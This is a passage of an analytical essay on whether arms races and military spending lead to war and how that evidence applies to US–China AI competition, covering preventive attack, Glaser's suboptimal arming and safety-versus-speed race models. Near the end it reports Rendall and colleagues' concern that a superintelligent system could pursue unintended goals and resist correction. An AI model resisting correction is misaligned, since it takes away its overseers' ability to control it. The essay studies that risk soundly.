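### Military spending since 1948

Economists have recently tested the effect of military spending in general rather than arms races. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years to compare each country with itself over time. They controlled for worldwide changes from year to year and for whether the country was already in a conflict, defined as fighting that killed at least 25 people in a year. Higher spending was not followed by more conflict in the short run, and it was followed by slightly less after ten years or more. That decrease came entirely from conflicts with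 rebels and other nonstate groups. Spending had no discernible effect on conflicts between states.

Benmelech and Monteiro then studied pairs of countries that had been in conflict at least once since 1948, using the equation

Yₜ₊ₕ = μ + λₜ + γₕ log(S₁ + S₂) + βYₜ₋₁ + ε

Y is 1 if the pair is in conflict and 0 if not, h is the number of years after the spending, and S₁ and S₂ are the two countries' military budgets. μ accounts for lasting differences between pairs, λₜ accounts for worldwide changes, and ε is the error. A positive γₕ would mean that higher joint spending was followed by more conflict h years later.

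Benmelech and Monteiro found that joint spending had no significant effect on direct conflict between the two states at any point in the following 20 years, although this test rests on only 40 conflicts. When they included indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies, an 11 percent rise in joint spending was followed ten years later by a fall of about 5 percent in the likelihood of conflict, from an average of 2 percent a year to about 1.9 percent. They argue that spending may reduce conflict by more than this estimate, because governments that expect a conflict tend to arm beforehand, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

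Their equation can't distinguish an arms race from a one-sided buildup, because it adds the two budgets together. Suppose one country spends 900 and the other 100. The total rises to 1,100 if both increase their budgets by 10 percent, if the smaller country doubles its budget, or if the larger one raises its own by about 11 percent. Only the first case could be an arms race. The data also begin after the Second World War, when Sample's figures no longer show a link between buildups and war among major powers, so the results don't contradict her findings for earlier periods.

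## How analyses of AI competition use the evidence, 2021–2026

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre uses Wallace's definition of an arms race to argue against the label "AI arms race", but he does not use Wallace's finding about war. He accepts that the United States and China arguably meet two parts of the definition, since they are roughly comparable in strength and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. He argues that spending on AI does not meet the definition. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

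### A small share and a fast-growing budget

The 0.7 percent is a share of one year's budget, while Wallace's criterion is growth in total military spending of more than 10 percent a year. A few hypothetical changes to a $700 billion budget, all adjusted for inflation, show how little the two are related.

| Change in one year | Growth in AI spending | Growth in total spending | Above 10 percent? |
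|---|---|---|---|
| AI rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, the rest stays level | 200% | 1.4% | No |
| AI stays level, the rest rises by $80 billion | 0% | 11.4% | Yes |
| AI rises from $5 billion to $80 billion, the rest stays level | 1,500% | 10.7% | Yes |

In the first case, the Pentagon triples its spending on AI and still falls far short of the threshold. In the second, it passes the threshold without increasing AI spending, perhaps by buying ships. For AI alone to raise total spending by 10 percent, the AI budget would have to grow to about fifteen times its size in a single year.

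Wallace's criterion can therefore help show whether the United States and China are in a general arms race, but not whether they are in one over AI. Applying it would require data on the growth of total military spending in both countries over several years, and Scharre's estimate covers only one country in one year.

A programme can be important even if its share of the economy or of military spending is small. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 1944, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Defence spending was more than a third of GDP that year, so the project made up only about 1 percent of military spending.

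Growth in military AI budgets would be a more direct measure, but it is hard to calculate. Scharre compares AI to electricity because it is a general-purpose technology, and analysts can't count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles. If an air force buys a maintenance system that uses some machine learning, an analyst could reasonably count all of its cost as AI spending, or almost none. Budgets that start near zero can also double quickly and still be small.

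Private companies account for most investment in AI. Their spending indicates how much effort is going into the technology, but little of it goes to weapons, so Scharre argues that including it would make the phrase "arms race" even less apt. This is a fair point about the label, but armed forces can later adapt what companies have built. A state could therefore gain military power with little increase in its own budget and almost no effect on Wallace's index.

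Scharre's figures support the limited conclusion that in 2020 the United States spent far too little on military AI to drive an arms race in Wallace's sense. Scharre still worries about the competition, which he calls a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. If one side automates its forces to react faster, the other may have to do the same, until a battle moves too quickly for political leaders to limit or end it. This worry is close to Wallace's tinderbox argument, because both concern what happens once a confrontation has begun.

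### Rivalry between the United States and China

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use the findings on war as well as the definition. They ask whether smaller wars, such as the one in Ukraine, make war between great powers more likely, and arms racing is one of the routes they examine. They are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. For example, Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons. They are much less sure that faster development leads to war between great powers.

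To support that step, they cite Rider, Findley and Diehl and write that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry. They add that the AI competition is taking place within the US–China rivalry, "where the historical record is least reassuring".

The original finding applies only to the later stages of a rivalry, after many militarized disputes. Hostility and economic competition do not put two states at that stage. Whether the United States and China are there depends on how often they have threatened or used force against each other, and on whether the count starts with the Korean War, when they fought each other, or with more recent tensions.

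Rider and his co-authors also used Diehl's measure, which is based only on total military spending, so two states could compete fiercely over AI without meeting its threshold. Their data include many arms races from before nuclear weapons. The link Sample found among major powers disappeared after the Second World War, so the older pattern may not apply to two nuclear powers.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, cite Wallace, Horn and Sample and call the evidence mixed. According to their summary, Sample's 1997 study found that most arms races are associated with a higher probability of conflict, but not those between bitter rivals or those involving nuclear buildups. If so, rivalry would be a reason to worry less about the United States and China, whereas Kempkey and colleagues treat it as a reason to worry more. Rider,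 Findley and Diehl are the better guide on rivalry because they examined how the effect of an arms race changes as a rivalry ages. The nuclear exception is easier to accept because it fits the pattern after 1945.

Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge Scharre's objection and note that arms races do not reliably cause war. They add that cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, which suggests that the new technology may favour defenders. Smaller wars could make great-power war more likely by speeding up military competition, and they judge this increase "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Their judgement does not cover the danger from AI racing as a whole.

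### Glaser's conditions for dangerous arming

Several analysts of AI competition draw on the political scientist Charles Glaser, who asks whether a state that arms had a better option. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quotes his description of "suboptimal arming", in which a state's decision to build up "is poorly matched to its security environment". As Scharre explains, Glaser thinks a state may sometimes be right to arm even though its rival will respond, but in other circumstances would be safer holding back or seeking an arms control agreement. Glaser also warns that capabilities that make attacking easier than defending can leave both states less secure.

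Glaser's distinction offers a way to interpret the correlation between arms races and war. If a state faces an aggressive rival and has no better option than to arm, a later war may owe more to the rival's aggression than to the weapons, which would make the association between the race and the war at least partly spurious. If restraint would have been safer, the decision to arm helps explain the war. Wallace and Diehl do not separate the two kinds of race in their tables.

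The "missile gap" led to a buildup based on a mistake. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. The Bulletin article is less critical of the Manhattan Project. By June 1942, Hitler had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, but American scientists did not know that, and the article says they were right to press ahead given the intelligence they had. A decision to race can therefore be reasonable at the time even if it rests on a false belief.

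Such mistakes may be easier to make with AI. The same article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state can fake advances in AI fairly easily and that rivals may then spend heavily to match abilities that do not exist.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply a similar caution to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to build it, but might feel compelled to if Americans insist that a race is under way. If that is right, an American sprint would be suboptimal in Glaser's sense, since it would bring about the competition the United States feared. This judgment depends on how well outsiders can read China's intentions, which Rendall and colleagues infer from what China says and does in public.

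### Attacking before a rival succeeds

Another group of arguments begins with an expected shift in power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites one study, by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, for the claim that arms races can cause conflict. The study supports that general claim, but its correlations do not show how often conflict began with an attack by a state that could not keep up, which is the cause Katzke and Futerman have in mind.

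Most of their case rests on two assumptions taken from people who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this. A rival would then have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Better security would protect the leader's lead from spies, but a rival that couldn't steal the research might turn to force.

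Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions. They want to show that anyone who accepts them should be afraid of a race.

A simple calculation shows what else has to be true before an attack makes sense. Suppose a government thinks that its rival will succeed with probability q if left alone, and that this success would cost the government L. An attack would stop the rival with probability s, at a cost of c, which includes the risk of retaliation. Attacking is then the better choice only if

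q × s × L > c

The loss has to be more than four times the cost of attacking if q and s are both 50 percent, and more than twenty times the cost if the government thinks its rival has only a 10 percent chance of success.

Rendall and colleagues also warn of preventive war, but give reasons to think that q and s may be low and c very high. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. On this last point they cite a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack.

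They add that these restraints could fail if one country's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

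The political scientist James Fearon questions how large L is. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), which RAND and Perry World House commissioned. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly enough to include superintelligence. To escape nuclear retaliation, he argues, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroys nearly all of its enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence. The first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time, and thousands of steps would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full.

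The defender could meanwhile add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. In terms of Intriligator and Brito's model, he expects f, the number of missiles that each attacking missile destroys, to stay low enough for the defender to retaliate.

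Fearon is persuasive about what a cautious government should believe, but frightened governments may not believe it. He accepts that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other is about to strike. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, makes the related point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even when those beliefs are wrong.

In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are. She compares such a period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. Faster progress towards AGI might therefore be safer, if governments can track it through signs such as test results and the amount of computing power in use.

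Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's model gives her some support, because in it uncertainty can lead even peaceful rivals to fight. But better information can also reveal that a rival is about to pull ahead, which would raise q. And a government that is racing has good reasons to hide its progress.

The RAND volume's reference list includes Scharre's article but nothing by Wallace, Diehl, Sample, or Intriligator and Brito. The omission matters less than it might seem, because the statistical studies concern growth in spending over several years, while the argument about preventive war concerns a single jump in power that one side expects. The Greek response to the Ottoman dreadnoughts is a closer precedent than the statistical findings, but Greek leaders knew roughly when the ships would arrive. With AI, a rival might not know whether the decisive system was a month away, ten years away or impossible.

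### Racing to be first

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why the older evidence may not apply to AI competition. In most races political scientists have studied, states built more of the kinds of weapons they already had. In a race to be first with a powerful new technology, a small lead may bring a very large reward, and the technology can cause a disaster even if nobody fights. They give the example of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak killed more than 100 people.

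In their model, two states have research capabilities x₁ and x₂ and choose levels of safety s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. State 1 wins the race with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

and if it wins, the chance of a disaster is 1 − s₁. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose two equal states choose the same level of safety, and then one of them lowers its own by 0.2. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to only 55 percent. If m is 10, it rises to 88 percent. In both cases the state has added 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster if it wins, but only in the second does it gain much in return.

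What the states know about each other also matters. If they can see that one is far ahead, the leader can be careful, but if they can see that they are nearly level, both cut back on safety. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is its lead in capability divided by η, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.09 gives only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. These numbers illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

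Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities usually lowers the risk of disaster compared with secrecy, but can raise it when small leads are decisive. The openness that Kreps recommends to prevent war could therefore make an accident more likely in a very close race.

There is some practical evidence that haste makes new military technology less safe. Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, a tilting-rotor aircraft, during which four crashes killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, so the case supports the claim that haste causes accidents but not the claim that foreign rivals cause the haste.

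Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a risk separate from war. They fear that a superintelligent system could pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist attempts to correct it, and that a race would leave less time and money for research on preventing this. The datasets on arms races and war cannot be used to estimate that danger, because they record only disputes and wars between states. Finding a weaker or stronger link between arms races and war would therefore not make loss of control any less or more likely.

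Scharre warns that armed forces may field AI systems before testing them properly, and that an accident with one during a crisis could cause an escalation that neither government wanted.
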